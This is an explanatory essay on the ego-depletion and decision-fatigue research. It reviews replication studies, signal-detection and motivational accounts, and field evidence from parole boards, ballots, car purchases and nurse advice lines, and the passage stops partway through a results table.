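In *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016), 23 laboratories ran the same computerised experiment with 2,141 people in total. The average effect size (d) was 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. Even the top of that range is about a quarter of the 2010 average.

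Baumeister objects that the procedure was poor. By his account, he suggested several that had worked, but the organisers wanted something quick that a computer could administer. He then passed on a colleague's suggestion without knowing much about it, and the team used a stripped-down version. He says a later reanalysis by the psychologist Junhua Dang found that people had become depleted only to a limited extent, but that to that extent the predicted effect appeared.

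Vohs then led a test of ego depletion with 36 laboratories and 3,531 people, using procedures that specialists in depletion helped to choose (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021, *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*). The test is hard to dismiss as the work of sceptics, since Vohs and Schmeichel had both worked on the 2008 paper about choosing.

Twenty of the laboratories asked people to cross out every letter E in a text. Half the participants then had to follow new rules about nearby vowels, so they had to stop themselves from crossing out some Es. Everyone then worked on tracing puzzles, as in the radish experiment. In the other 16 laboratories, people wrote a story for five minutes, with or without a ban on the letters A and N. They then answered questions that required careful estimation, such as how many seeds are in a watermelon.

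The average d was 0.06, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14. The team also compared the hypothesis of no effect with the hypothesis of an effect somewhere around 0.30, a value they had chosen in advance as a compromise between the 2010 and 2016 averages. The data were about four times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second.

These figures exclude 30% of the participants under criteria the team had set in advance, such as making too many errors, using a phone or not being a native speaker of the laboratory's language. With everyone included, d was 0.08 and statistically significant. Baumeister calls this a "perfectly mixed" outcome and complains that the journal's editor had the team bury the successful analysis in an online supplement, but the published paper's abstract reports it. The two estimates are nearly the same, and under either one, a depleted person would do worse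 than a comparison person only about 52% of the time.

### An effect after half an hour

The latest large test gave a very different result. Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025, *Revisiting Ego Depletion*) thought earlier tests had not tired people enough, so they had participants do an antisaccade task for 30 to 40 minutes. When something flashed on one side of a screen, participants had to resist a strong reflex to look at it and look the other way. They then did a go/no-go task, in which they had to respond quickly to most signals but hold back when a particular one appeared.

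People get worse at holding back responses after half an hour or more of work that demands close attention. Across 14 samples with 2,078 people, the effect size (d) was between 0.31 and 0.35, and the results varied no more between samples than chance would predict. With samples this large and consistent, chance is very unlikely to explain the effect.

Baumeister considers the matter settled and describes the effect as medium to large. By the usual convention, in which 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, the effect is between small and medium. It is about half the 2010 average and a third the size of several effects in the 2008 paper on choosing.

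The result also weakens one of his explanations for the earlier failures, that multi-laboratory tests tend to fail when a computer rather than a person administers them. Dang and colleagues found the effect with the kind of tasks that computers usually run, and some of their samples took part online. The length or difficulty of the task seems a better explanation.

It is unclear what got tired. The antisaccade and go/no-go tasks both require people to stop a response. Practising one for half an hour could wear out that specific ability, or people could simply get bored and stop trying. Under the 1998 theory, resisting chocolate would affect work on a puzzle, which is a much bolder claim. In a comment on Baumeister's essay, a reader quotes the psychologist Michael Inzlicht as saying that the new procedure looks more like the ones researchers use to produce fatigue.

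### From running out to holding back

The theory has changed since 1998. The original version was that people used up their energy and didn't have enough left for the second task. But in experiments, depleted people could still do well if they had a good enough incentive, which would be impossible if they had run out. Baumeister concluded that they were conserving what remained, as a tired runner slows down long before the muscles fail. He adds that people who push themselves for an incentive are even more depleted afterwards.

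Baumeister and Vohs suggest that the brain monitors how fast it is using energy and cuts back when the rate is unsustainable. It may release more energy if the task is important, the demands are exceptionally high, or the person expects to recover soon.

The idea that people conserve energy is a reasonable response to the incentive experiments and fits what people know about physical tiredness, but it makes the theory harder to test. If performance drops on the second task, the explanation is that people were conserving energy. If it doesn't drop, they may have cared enough about the task to draw on their reserves, or the first task may not have depleted them. Without a separate measure of depletion or motivation, either result would fit the theory.

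Baumeister says a genuine failure would be an experiment that creates the depleted state but finds none of its usual consequences. He says such failures are very rare. Whether he is right depends on how researchers can tell that someone is depleted.

If effort is the sign that a task uses up self-control, a writing task in the 2021 test by Vohs and colleagues is a good candidate. People who had to avoid the letters A and N rated the task as far more difficult and effortful than the other writers did (d = 3.09). Before collecting their results, the team had predicted that a more effortful first task would do more harm. Yet the people who avoided A and N did no worse on their later answers (d = 0.01, interval −0.10 to 0.12). Across the whole test, the depleted and comparison groups also reported about the same motivation, so there is no sign that depleted people were making a special effort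 to compensate.

A defender of the theory could reply that tiredness, not effort, is the sign that self-control has been used up. Across the 2021 test, the demanding tasks made people only slightly more tired (d = 0.24), and in an exploratory analysis, the effect on the second task was larger among those who reported more fatigue. But people rated their fatigue after the second task, so some may have reported feeling tired because they had struggled with it. People also weren't assigned to feel tired, and those who found the writing task exhausting might have found the next task hard anyway.

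Using tiredness as the sign of depletion also leaves the 2008 paper with no good evidence that choosing depleted anyone. In a pilot study for the paper, 34 students either made 60 choices or rated products, and the choosers reported no more fatigue than the raters. The pilot was small and used far fewer than 292 choices, so it can't rule out a difference. Among the shoppers in Salt Lake City, tiredness did not predict how many sums they solved.

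The conservation version makes one prediction that could fail. Suppose researchers tire half of their participants, offer everyone good money for a second task, and then give them an unpaid third task. If people conserve energy, the tired group should match the others on the paid task, then fall further behind on the unpaid one than a tired group that was not paid for the second task. If a large preregistered experiment tired people as much as Dang and colleagues did and found no such extra drop, the idea of a reserve would be hard to defend.

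### From attention tasks to ordinary choices

The result from Dang and colleagues shows that a long, demanding attention task can impair self-control, but not that choosing can. Someone in an antisaccade task has to override a reflex repeatedly, while someone who prefers a red T-shirt to a black one may have nothing to override. The idea that both use the same resource still rests largely on the small experiments from 2008, because none of the three multi-laboratory tests described here used choosing as the first task.

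If the 2016 and 2021 tests were too short to deplete people, the small experiments on choosing become harder to believe too. Configuring the Dell computer took the choosers about four and a half minutes on average. Students spent eight minutes choosing degree courses and 12 minutes on the last set of choices about their psychology course. At the pace of the pilot study, 292 choices would take about 17 minutes. Yet the reported effects were between 0.6 and 1.3, two to four times as large as the one that followed 30 to 40 minutes of antisaccades. To produce such large effects so quickly, choosing would have to be more tiring per minute than deliberately suppressing a reflex.

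Ordinary decisions are also usually more spread out. A shopper walks between shelves, and a manager takes phone calls and eats lunch between meetings. Even a nurse on an advice line, who makes decisions continuously, is also listening to callers and typing notes. If that nurse's judgement got worse over a shift, the attention task would make general mental fatigue a plausible cause, but it would not show that the number of decisions in particular was responsible.

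A slip on a go/no-go task, which is a failure to hold back within a fraction of a second, is also a different kind of mistake from a bad decision. Someone who chooses a pension fund badly usually does so for other reasons, such as not reading about the fees, and has time to notice the mistake. Baumeister points to evidence from working life, including doctors who prescribe unnecessary antibiotics, and his colleagues cite a well-known study of parole judges. This evidence concerns real decisions, but outside the lab it is hard to separate the effect of deciding from the effects of time, hunger and workload.

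A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could have some people choose between products for 40 minutes while others rate the same products for the same time, and then give everyone a new decision with a known best answer. They would need about 290 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Dang and colleagues found. The 2008 experiments in the table had between 24 and 64 people each. If the choosers decided worse than the raters, the difference would have to come from choosing, since both groups would have looked at the same products for the same time.

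## Other reasons why repeated decisions change

Someone who has approved forty expense claims may check the next one less carefully because they are bored or have learned that most claims are honest. After six approvals in a row, they may also feel that a bad claim is due. Any of these could look like decision fatigue in a chart of decisions by time of day, even if the person's mental energy was not depleted.

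### Less able or less strict

A reviewer who starts letting more bad claims through may have become worse at telling sound claims from flawed ones, or may still tell them apart as well as before but have become easier to satisfy. Signal detection theory separates these two changes.

The theory supposes that each claim leaves the reviewer with an impression of how sound it is. Sound claims make a better impression on average, but some flawed ones look fine too. The reviewer accepts every claim whose impression is above some cut-off. Discrimination ($d'$) is the distance between the average impressions that sound and flawed claims make. The acceptance threshold ($c$) is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages, and it is negative for a lenient reviewer. If both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width, two percentages are enough to calculate both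 numbers:

$$d' = z(\text{share of sound items accepted}) - z(\text{share of flawed items accepted})$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{share of sound items accepted}) + z(\text{share of flawed items accepted})\right]$$

Here $z$ turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1.

A hypothetical reviewer accepts 80% of sound claims and 30% of flawed ones in the morning. These rates correspond to z values of 0.84 and −0.52. The table shows two possible outcomes for the afternoon, and its last column assumes that half of all claims are flawed.

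| | Sound claims accepted | Flawed claims accepted | d′ | c | All claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 | 55% |
| Afternoon, more lenient | 90% | 47% | 1.36 | −0.60 | 69% |
| Afternoon, less discriminating | 70% | 44% | 0.68 | −0.19 | 57% |

A manager who counted only the flawed claims that were approved would see a similar problem on either afternoon. The overall approval rate would reveal the leniency, but a manager who tracked only that rate could easily miss the more serious change, which is a reduced ability to tell flawed claims from sound ones.

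Leniency can even improve decisions. If four in five claims are sound, becoming more lenient in the afternoon raises the share of correct verdicts from 78% to 83%, while becoming worse at telling sound claims from unsound ones lowers it to 67%.

To calculate d′, researchers need to know which items were flawed. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in d′ from 1.37 to 0.68, they would need roughly 120 sound and 120 flawed claims in the morning and the same again in the afternoon. Most field studies of decision fatigue have no record of the right answers, so researchers can't tell which kind of change they have found.

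### Losing interest

Inzlicht and Schmeichel (2012), in *What is ego depletion?*, proposed that exerting self-control temporarily changes people's motivation and attention. After working at something out of duty, people become keener on things they enjoy and less alert to signs that they should restrain themselves. In a 2010 experiment by Schmeichel and two colleagues, people who had just exerted self-control were better than others at making out a dollar sign, but no better at making out a percent sign. A general shortage of energy does not easily explain this result, because it should not have made people better at spotting either symbol.

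Inzlicht and Schmeichel wanted to explain an effect that the large preregistered tests have since put in doubt, and Vohs's 36-laboratory test also found little difference in motivation. Their account may therefore be a good explanation of an effect that short laboratory tasks rarely produce. It seems more promising for a whole afternoon of dull work. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* now describes decision fatigue in similar terms, as a move away from effortful decisions.

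People can concentrate on only a few things at once, so concentrating on one task means giving up the benefits of concentrating on another. *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance* (Kurzban, Myers and colleagues, 2013) proposes that people experience this opportunity cost as the unpleasant feeling of effort.

Suppose a reviewer needs a minute to check a claim properly, and one check in ten catches an error worth $5. A minute of checking is then worth 50 cents. In the morning, the best alternative, such as reading messages, is worth 30 cents to the reviewer. By mid-afternoon there are more messages, and a minute spent reading them is worth 60 cents. Checking now feels like a strain, so the reviewer skims. The reviewer would go back to checking properly if an error were worth $8, because a check would then be worth 80 cents, or if someone took the messages away.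 A theory of spent energy would not predict that removing the messages has this effect.

The weakness of this explanation is that researchers can't directly observe how much the reviewer values the alternative. Unless they measure or control that value, they can explain any decline by assuming that the alternative had become more attractive.

The account also overlaps with Baumeister's. *When do we experience effort?* notes that on cost-based accounts the feeling of effort could also signal direct costs, such as the use of metabolic resources. This is close to Baumeister's later view that people hold back to conserve energy. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* combines the two kinds of cost with limits on how much people can process at once, and adds that the brain systems used for effortful work may weaken with use.

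### Believing that willpower runs out

Perhaps people give up after hard work because they expect to be worn out. In *Ego Depletion—Is It All in Your Head?*, Job, Dweck and Walton (2010) asked 60 people whether they thought willpower was limited. Half of them then did the demanding version of the letter-crossing task, and afterwards everyone did a Stroop task. Only those who thought willpower was limited did worse on the Stroop task after the demanding version. In a second study, the researchers changed people's beliefs about willpower and found the same pattern.

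The statistics in the first study look unsound, although one commentator called the finding "the biggest bombshell" against the resource theory. Each of the 60 people did 24 difficult Stroop trials. According to Miyake and Carruth (2023), in *On the robustness and replicability of the moderating influence of willpower mindset*, the reported figures suggest that the analysis treated these as 1,440 independent observations. Twenty-four answers from one person provide much less information than one answer from each of 24 people. If answers from the same person correlated at only 0.1, the 1,440 trials would provide about as much information as 436 independent ones.

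Carruth, Ramos and Miyake repeated the study with 187 people and a preregistered plan in *Does willpower mindset really moderate the ego-depletion effect?* (2023). They found no depletion overall and no sign that it depended on people's beliefs about willpower. They had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about d = 0.41, so they could easily have missed a small one.

Miyake and Carruth then reviewed 13 studies that tested whether people's beliefs about willpower mattered. Eight found no significant difference, including the 36-laboratory test by Vohs and colleagues. Of the other five, only one clearly supported the original claim, and two found the opposite, with more depletion among people who thought willpower was unlimited. Every study that gave people the beliefs questionnaire after the first task, five in all, found no significant difference, so answering it beforehand may influence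 how people behave.

Counting studies this way is crude, and the review left out experiments that tried to change people's beliefs. But there was little depletion for beliefs to explain, since the average effect in the 36-laboratory test was 0.06. If half of the participants believed willpower was limited and only they showed depletion, the average effect among them would still be only about 0.12.

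The resource theorists Vohs, Baumeister and Schmeichel (2012) replied differently in *Motivation, personal beliefs, and limited resources all contribute to self-control*. They accepted that beliefs about willpower matter, but argued that these stop helping once people are badly depleted. They used a slanted questionnaire to persuade students that willpower was either limited or unlimited. Some students then chose between products for four minutes and did a short Stroop task. Others did both tasks, and also stifled their reactions to a comedy video and did the letter-crossing task.

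After two tasks, students who had come to see willpower as unlimited did better than other students on questions that required careful estimation and were more willing to wait a week for a larger sum of money. After four tasks, they did worse than the others on the estimates and were no more willing to wait for the larger sum. In a second experiment, with 209 students, telling people that the research would help consumers live better lives improved their results after one task but not after three.

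If this is right, beliefs and motivation can't be the full explanation. But the first experiment had only about 13 people in each group, and the two contrasting results on the estimates had p-values of about 0.045 and 0.03. The students who did more tasks also spent longer in the laboratory, as Vohs and her co-authors acknowledge, so they may simply have been more bored.

### Watching and getting used to things

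During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed more signals as a watch went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps and respond to its rare double-length jumps. In results he published in 1948, they missed about 15% of these jumps in the first half hour and more than 25% after that. People who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their early performance.

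Attention can fade while people watch a pointer, a task that involves hardly any deciding. Mistakes late in a shift therefore need not come from the number of decisions people have made.

As time passes, people in such tasks often miss more real signals but also raise fewer false alarms, which suggests that they are partly becoming more reluctant to report anything. A claims reviewer who is reluctant to report flaws is being lenient. In 1979, the psychologist Raja Parasuraman concluded that the ability to tell signals from non-signals declines mainly when events come quickly and people have to compare each one with something held in memory. A reviewer who checks a fast stream of claims against remembered rules is doing roughly that kind of task.

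Habituation, a weakening response to something a person meets repeatedly, can happen much faster. In a 2015 brain-imaging study of computer security warnings, Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues found that activity in visual areas fell sharply the second time people saw the same warning. It fell less when the warning's appearance kept changing. A tired person should respond sluggishly to both new and old warnings, whereas a habituated person should notice a new one. Researchers can therefore distinguish fatigue from habituation by changing only the warning's appearance.

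### Learning what to trust

People sometimes check less because of what they have learned from earlier checks. A reviewer who has found most of a hundred claims sound can reasonably give the next doubtful one the benefit of the doubt.

Signal detection theory shows how far the threshold should move. Let $p$ be the share of items that are sound, and suppose that accepting a flawed item is as costly as rejecting a sound one. The threshold that gives the most correct verdicts is

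$$c = \frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The hypothetical reviewer's morning threshold of −0.16 is best if 55% of claims are sound, and the lenient afternoon threshold of −0.60 is best if 69% are. A reviewer who started out assuming 55% and learned during the morning that the true share was 69% would be right to switch from the first threshold to the second. Someone who saw only that the share of flawed claims accepted had risen from 30% to 47% could well attribute the change to fatigue.

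People can also learn to trust a system too much. In a 1993 experiment on a flight simulator, Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked people to catch the failures of an automatic monitoring system while doing other tasks. People whose system had constant reliability caught about a third of its failures, while those whose system kept switching between more and less reliable caught about four-fifths. The first group had apparently made up their minds about the system and stopped watching it closely.

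Trust is justified only if later items resemble the earlier ones and mistakes aren't too serious. Misplaced trust is also hard to correct, because a reviewer who no longer opens the receipts won't find out if the claims get worse.

### Expecting a run to end

A reviewer can also misjudge an item because of the ones before it. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a random event becomes less likely because it has just happened, as when a roulette player bets on black after a run of reds. A reviewer with this belief would expect a flawed claim after several sound ones, and so might reject a borderline claim.

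In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) looked for this pattern in 150,357 decisions by 357 US asylum judges. Courts assign cases to these judges at random, and the judges hear them in the order they arrive, so one verdict shouldn't predict the next. Across all the cases, judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after a grant than after a denial.

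The gap rose to 3.3 percentage points when the researchers excluded judges who nearly always ruled the same way and compared similar types of case heard on the same day. An effect of that size implies that about 1.6% of those decisions would otherwise have gone the other way. Judges were 5.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after two grants in a row than after two denials, which is a substantial difference for an applicant given the average grant rate of 29%.

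The asylum records don't show which verdicts were mistakes, but Chen and colleagues also analysed an experiment in which they could identify mistakes. Loan officers in India (188, according to Chicago Booth's *What's Next, Heads or Tails?*) each judged sets of six real past applications in random order. They approved 78% of the loans that had turned out well and 62% of those that had not, a d′ of only 0.47. They were right about 65% of the time, slightly less often than if they had approved every application, since two-thirds of the loans were good.

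When loan officers were paid the same for every approval, whether the loan was good or bad, they were 8 percentage points less likely to approve a loan if they had approved the previous one. Among officers with moderate approval rates, the difference was 23 points. When pay depended on accuracy, the difference shrank to about 5 points in that group and almost disappeared among officers overall.

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2015) noted in slides with the same title that every set contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones. Of the other five loans in a set, three were good if the one just reviewed was good, and four were good if it was bad. Officers were therefore slightly right to expect a reversal, though nobody had told them so. The researchers reply that officers who had worked this out should have used it most when accuracy paid, but the opposite happened. The results also barely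 changed when the researchers adjusted for whether the current loan was good.

A third test comes from baseball, where cameras record exactly where each pitch went. Umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had called the previous pitch a strike, even for pitches in the same place. The gap more than doubled for pitches near the edge of the strike zone, possibly because those are harder to judge. In the formula for the best threshold, an expectation about the next item moves the threshold less as d′ grows, so the expectation matters most when the item is hard to judge.

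Another explanation is contrast, since a mediocre application may look worse straight after an excellent one. Chen and colleagues found that when they controlled for the previous verdict, the quality of the previous case made no difference to the next decision. This favours the gambler's fallacy, but they measured quality imperfectly and don't rule out contrast.

Recent work on the gambler's fallacy supports the idea that people expect reversals. A 2025 paper found no robust fallacy when people watched truly random sequences of coloured balls and gave probabilities for the next one instead of naming a colour. Van den Berg, Doroc and colleagues (2026), in *Replication Report*, reanalysed the data and did find the fallacy, which grew stronger as a streak got longer. It may also be hard to correct, as Shue told Chicago Booth that reminding people that coin flips are unrelated has had limited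 success.

This effect does not depend on how many decisions a person has made. A judge could show it on the second case of the morning, and Chen and colleagues adjusted for the time of day. The effect makes people stricter after an approval and more lenient after a rejection, so the overall approval rate may not change.

A shift in how readily a reviewer accepts claims can look like poor discrimination when researchers pool the decisions. Suppose a reviewer accepts 90% of sound claims and 47% of flawed ones after a rejection, but 66% and 17% after an approval. Discrimination, measured by d′, is about 1.36 in both cases. If half the claims follow each kind of verdict, the pooled acceptance rates are 78% and 32%, which give a d′ of 1.24.

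### What each account predicts

The accounts differ most in their predictions about breaks. Most entries in this table follow from the proposed mechanism, and researchers have directly tested only some of them.

| Account | Speed | Accuracy | Use of defaults | After a break | If accuracy pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation shifts from duty to reward | Faster on dull items | Falls when items need care | Rises if the default is easier | Recovers, especially after something enjoyable | Improves |
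| Effort as the cost of forgone activities | Faster when something better is available | Falls as alternatives improve | Rises if it frees up time | Recovers only if the alternative becomes less tempting | Improves |
| Belief that willpower is limited | Faster among believers | Falls among believers | Rises among believers | Recovers if people expect it to | Probably improves |
| Declining vigilance | Slower to notice flaws | More flaws missed | Rises if doing nothing means acceptance | Recovers | Improves somewhat |
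| Habituation | Faster on familiar items | Falls for familiar warnings, not new ones | Rises if people stop noticing the prompt | Recovers partly, then fades again quickly | Improves if people look deliberately |
| Justified trust | Faster | Stays the same or rises overall, though more flaws get through | Rises if past defaults were good | No change | Little change unless mistakes become costlier |
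| Expecting a run to end | No steady trend | Errors depend on recent verdicts | No steady trend | Sequence effect weakens | Sequence effect weakens |

Paying people for accuracy is a poor way to distinguish between most of these explanations. If they do better when paid, they may have been losing interest, drawn to something else, or even saving energy because they were tired, as Baumeister suggests.

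A break helps distinguish tiredness from learned trust. If a reviewer's approval rate climbs all morning and drops back after lunch, learned trust is an unlikely reason, because the reviewer would still remember how reliable the earlier claims were. If the rate stays high after lunch, tiredness is the less likely reason. This test requires the claims before and after lunch to be similar.

Several of these changes can also happen to the same person on the same day. A reviewer might reasonably become more lenient in the first hour, after finding that most claims are sound, and then lose concentration in the third. The reviewer would approve more flawed claims in both cases, but d′ would fall only in the third hour.

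## Repeated decisions in courts, clinics and elections

The most famous evidence on how breaks affect decisions comes from two parole boards in Israel. On each board, a judge rules on prisoners' requests with advice from a criminologist and a social worker. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days. Most of the requests were for parole, and the rest were for changes such as the removal of a tracking device.

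On an average day, a judge ruled on about 23 cases, at roughly six minutes each, and stopped twice to eat. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, almost none by the end, and about 65% again after the meal.

Success rates for prisoners with similar records differed greatly between the start and end of a session. Among men with a rehabilitation plan and no earlier prison terms, 52% to 63% succeeded if they were among the first three cases, depending on how long they had served, compared with 9% to 27% if they were among the last three.

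Danziger and colleagues suggest that judges tired by repeated rulings fall back on refusing as the default. Refusals do seem easier, since they took 5.2 minutes on average, against 7.4 for favourable rulings, and the written verdicts were about half as long. Nearly half of the refusals only postponed the matter, usually for about a month, so some judges may have been putting off a decision rather than deciding against the prisoner.

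The team also tried to separate the effect of the number of rulings from that of the time spent on them. When they put both into one analysis, only the number predicted refusals. This favours decision fatigue over ordinary tiredness, but only weakly, because the two measures were closely correlated (0.72). The researchers couldn't tell whether food, rest or a better mood made the difference after a break, and they didn't directly measure mental depletion.

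The effect is suspiciously large. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, calculates that a fall from 65% to 5% equals a d of 1.96. In the experiments by Dang and colleagues, half an hour or more of demanding attention work had an effect of about 0.33, which would lower a success rate of 65% to about 51%. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, quotes the psychologist Daniel Lakens, who dismissed the parole study solely because of the size of its effect. Lakens argued that if hunger affected people so strongly, society would have organised itself around the problem.

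Danziger and colleagues described three possible patterns to 16 board members. None of the members picked the right one, and 15 said that the order of cases made no difference. The researchers also note that the drop in favorable rulings is smaller in most sessions, at about 45 percentage points when only the first 80% of cases are counted.

### The order of the cases

The parole study's conclusion holds only if the order of the cases was unrelated to their merits. Danziger and colleagues argued that it was unrelated, because the order depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived. The lawyers waited in a room where they could not follow the hearings, so they could not learn which places in the queue were best. Prisoners at the start and end of sessions also had similar records.

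Jeffrey Rachlinski, who studies judges' decisions at Cornell, was sceptical from the start. Scientific American's *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice* (2011) reported that he suspected the judges had ordered their cases without the researchers realising it. Levav replied that the secretary of the proceedings had confirmed the order was arbitrary.

Later that year, Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed nine people, including three lawyers and a parole judge, who gave a different account. They said the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that within each session prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. In the data the two researchers analysed, these prisoners made up about a third of cases and won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with a lawyer. A lawyer with several clients could also choose whose case to present first, and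 may have begun with the strongest.

Differences in legal representation alone would produce a much smaller drop than the one in the study. If every session began with only represented prisoners and ended with only unrepresented ones, the success rate would fall from 35% to 15%. To reach 65% at the start, the early cases would also have to be unusually strong. They could be if lawyers put clients with the strongest cases first, but nobody has shown that they did this often enough to produce that rate.

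Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso replied that the order of cases did not depend on the prison and that lawyers with several clients were too rare to matter. They also reported that the downward trend remained after they adjusted for legal representation. Chatziathanasiou finds the reply inconclusive because it had data on the prisons for only five of the 50 days and didn't report whether the trend shrank after the adjustment.

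Their original defence, that the order of cases depended on when the lawyers arrived, also fits the critics' account rather well, because a prisoner without a lawyer has nobody whose arrival would move the case up the order.

### A judge who watches the clock

Glöckner showed that part of the pattern could appear even if the cases came in random order and the judge never got tired. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will make fewer of them at the end of a session.

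His computer simulation generated 10,000 cases in random order, 36% of which deserved a favourable ruling, as in the real data. Favourable cases lasted 7.37 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.21, with a standard deviation of two minutes in one version. The simulated judge worked through the cases until the next one would have taken the session to 60 minutes or more, then started the next session with that case.

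The table, calculated from those figures, shows how likely the next case is to fit into the time left and how many of the cases that fit are favourable.

| Minutes left | Favourable cases that fit | Unfavourable cases that fit | Favourable share of cases heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| 10 | 91% | 99% | 34% |
| 7 | 43% | 81% | 23% |
| 5 | 12% | 46% | 13% |
| 3 | 1% | 13% | 6% |

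The judge can start almost any case with 15 minutes left. With five minutes left, nearly half of the unfavourable cases still fit in the time but few of the favourable ones do, so only 13% of the cases the judge hears then are favourable, even though the judge applies the same standards throughout.

The postponed cases also explain why sessions start well for prisoners. Imagine all the cases laid end to end along a line, with each one as long as the time it takes. A time limit is more likely to fall within a long case than a short one, just as a dart is more likely to hit a wide stripe. The chance that the postponed case is favourable is therefore the share of the judge's time that favourable cases take up:

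$$\frac{0.36 \times 7.37}{0.36 \times 7.37 + 0.64 \times 5.21} \approx 0.44$$

This matches the simulation, in which about 45% of first cases were favourable. However widely case lengths vary, postponing single cases can't raise the success rate at the start of a session much above 44%, so it can't fully explain the real rate of 65%.

The simulated judge also has to guess how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues say that the judges knew nothing about upcoming cases, but the amount of paperwork or the presence of a lawyer might have been enough for a rough guess. Glöckner also simulated a judge who can't guess and stops once time has run out. The decline then disappeared, as one would expect.

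The drop in favourable rulings reappeared in Glöckner's simulation, at about 15 percentage points, after he made two changes. He made neighbouring rulings slightly alike, as the real ones seemed to be, and he left out the last 5% of the data from each session, as the original graph does. Favourable rulings take longer, so they are more likely to be under way when time runs out, and cutting off the ends of sessions removes too many of them.

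Glöckner estimates that time management could account for a drop of 15 to 45 points. Time management doesn't easily explain why judges were also lenient first thing in the morning, since they would rarely have carried a case over from the day before. He suggests that lawyers may be especially likely to attend the first case of the day.

We therefore can't tell from the parole data how much of the decline, if any, came from making decisions. Outsiders can't reanalyse the records to find out, because the people who supplied them did not let the researchers share the data. Andersson and colleagues mention an unpublished follow-up that found a weaker effect, and later court studies with conflicting results. A smaller effect may well be real, but even a large one would not show that judges decided worse before lunch, since nobody recorded which prisoners should have been released.

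The study remains popular despite this. Chatziathanasiou counts well over a thousand citations and finds that people often use it to argue for automated aids in court, on the grounds that machines do not get hungry.

### Cars and ballots

Levav had already worked with Heitmann and other colleagues on an experiment with car buyers. The researchers set the order of the menus themselves, which avoids any dispute over it. The buyers were customers in Germany spending their own money, and one menu offered 56 interior colours. They were more likely to accept the manufacturer's default later in the sequence, particularly after long menus. Changing the order of the menus changed the average price of a car by more than €1,500.

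That is a large sum for menu order to account for, but it does not show that anyone bought a worse car. Order also affects more than how tired buyers are. Someone who has just paid extra for a powerful engine may accept the standard wheels to stay within budget, while someone who chose the wheels first had no such reason to economise.

Voters also make a series of decisions. In *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour* (2016), the economists Ned Augenblick and Scott Nicholson studied voting in California, where some ballots contain more local contests than others. The same contest therefore appears near the top of one voter's ballot and further down another's. Both voters have the same options in that contest, so the number of options can't explain any difference in how people vote on it.

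When a contest came further down the ballot, voters were more likely to skip it, vote for the first candidate listed, or vote against a proposed change in the law. Augenblick and Nicholson estimate that without this effect, abstentions would fall by 8%, for example from 25 in 100 voters to about 23, and 6% of the propositions in their data would have passed instead of failing.

The ballot study is better evidence than the parole study that earlier decisions affect later ones, because nobody arranged the contests according to how voters would respond to them. It doesn't show why earlier decisions have this effect, since a voter may be mentally tired by the thirtieth contest, or may be bored and want to go home. It is also hard to call the later votes worse, because skipping a contest one knows nothing about could be the responsible thing to do.

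### Two telephone advice lines

Nurses who give medical advice by telephone make similar decisions all day, so researchers in Scotland and Sweden have studied them to look for decision fatigue. The Scottish study, *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019) by Julia Allan and colleagues, analysed about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on the NHS 24 helpline. The outcome was whether the nurse arranged for the caller to see another health professional the same day, which is the safest decision but uses the most resources.

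The odds that a nurse would make the cautious decision to refer a caller rose by 5.5% with every call since the nurse's last break, and by 49% on average from just after one break to just before the next. If nurses referred half of their callers right after a break, they would refer about 60% right before the next one.

Neither the number of calls since the start of the shift nor the hours worked made a significant difference. So if decisions wear nurses down, a break must restore them almost completely. The timing of breaks could also have produced the pattern. Nurses who put off a break because urgent calls keep coming in will make more cautious decisions before the break, even if they aren't tired.

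Andersson and colleagues sought an undistorted comparison using Sweden's 1177 line, which passes calls to nurses in a nearly random order. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning and to 19.3% at around six in the evening. Even with nearly random ordering, this difference does not establish decision fatigue, because the mix of complaints, such as chest pain and sore throats, varies with the time of day. The opening hours of local clinics may also affect who calls.

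The team solved this by comparing nurses during the overlap between shifts on weekday afternoons. The nurses finishing the morning shift had been at work for 6.5 hours on average and had taken about 26 calls. Those starting the afternoon shift had been there just over half an hour and had taken about four. Both groups took calls from the same queue, so whether a caller reached a tired nurse or a fresh one was largely random. Most nurses also worked both kinds of shift on different days.

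Another test compared the five calls before a break with the five after it, during busy periods. Andersson and colleagues developed both tests on earlier records of about 203,000 calls and fixed their plan before obtaining the new data, which covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses. The main tests used at most 9,648 of these calls for the overlapping shifts and 3,794 for the breaks.

The researchers predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings and would more often give their usual rating for each kind of complaint. Positive numbers in the table fit those predictions.

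| Comparison | Outcome | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of morning shift against start of afternoon shift | Urgency rating (d) | 0.05 | −0.002 to 0.10 |
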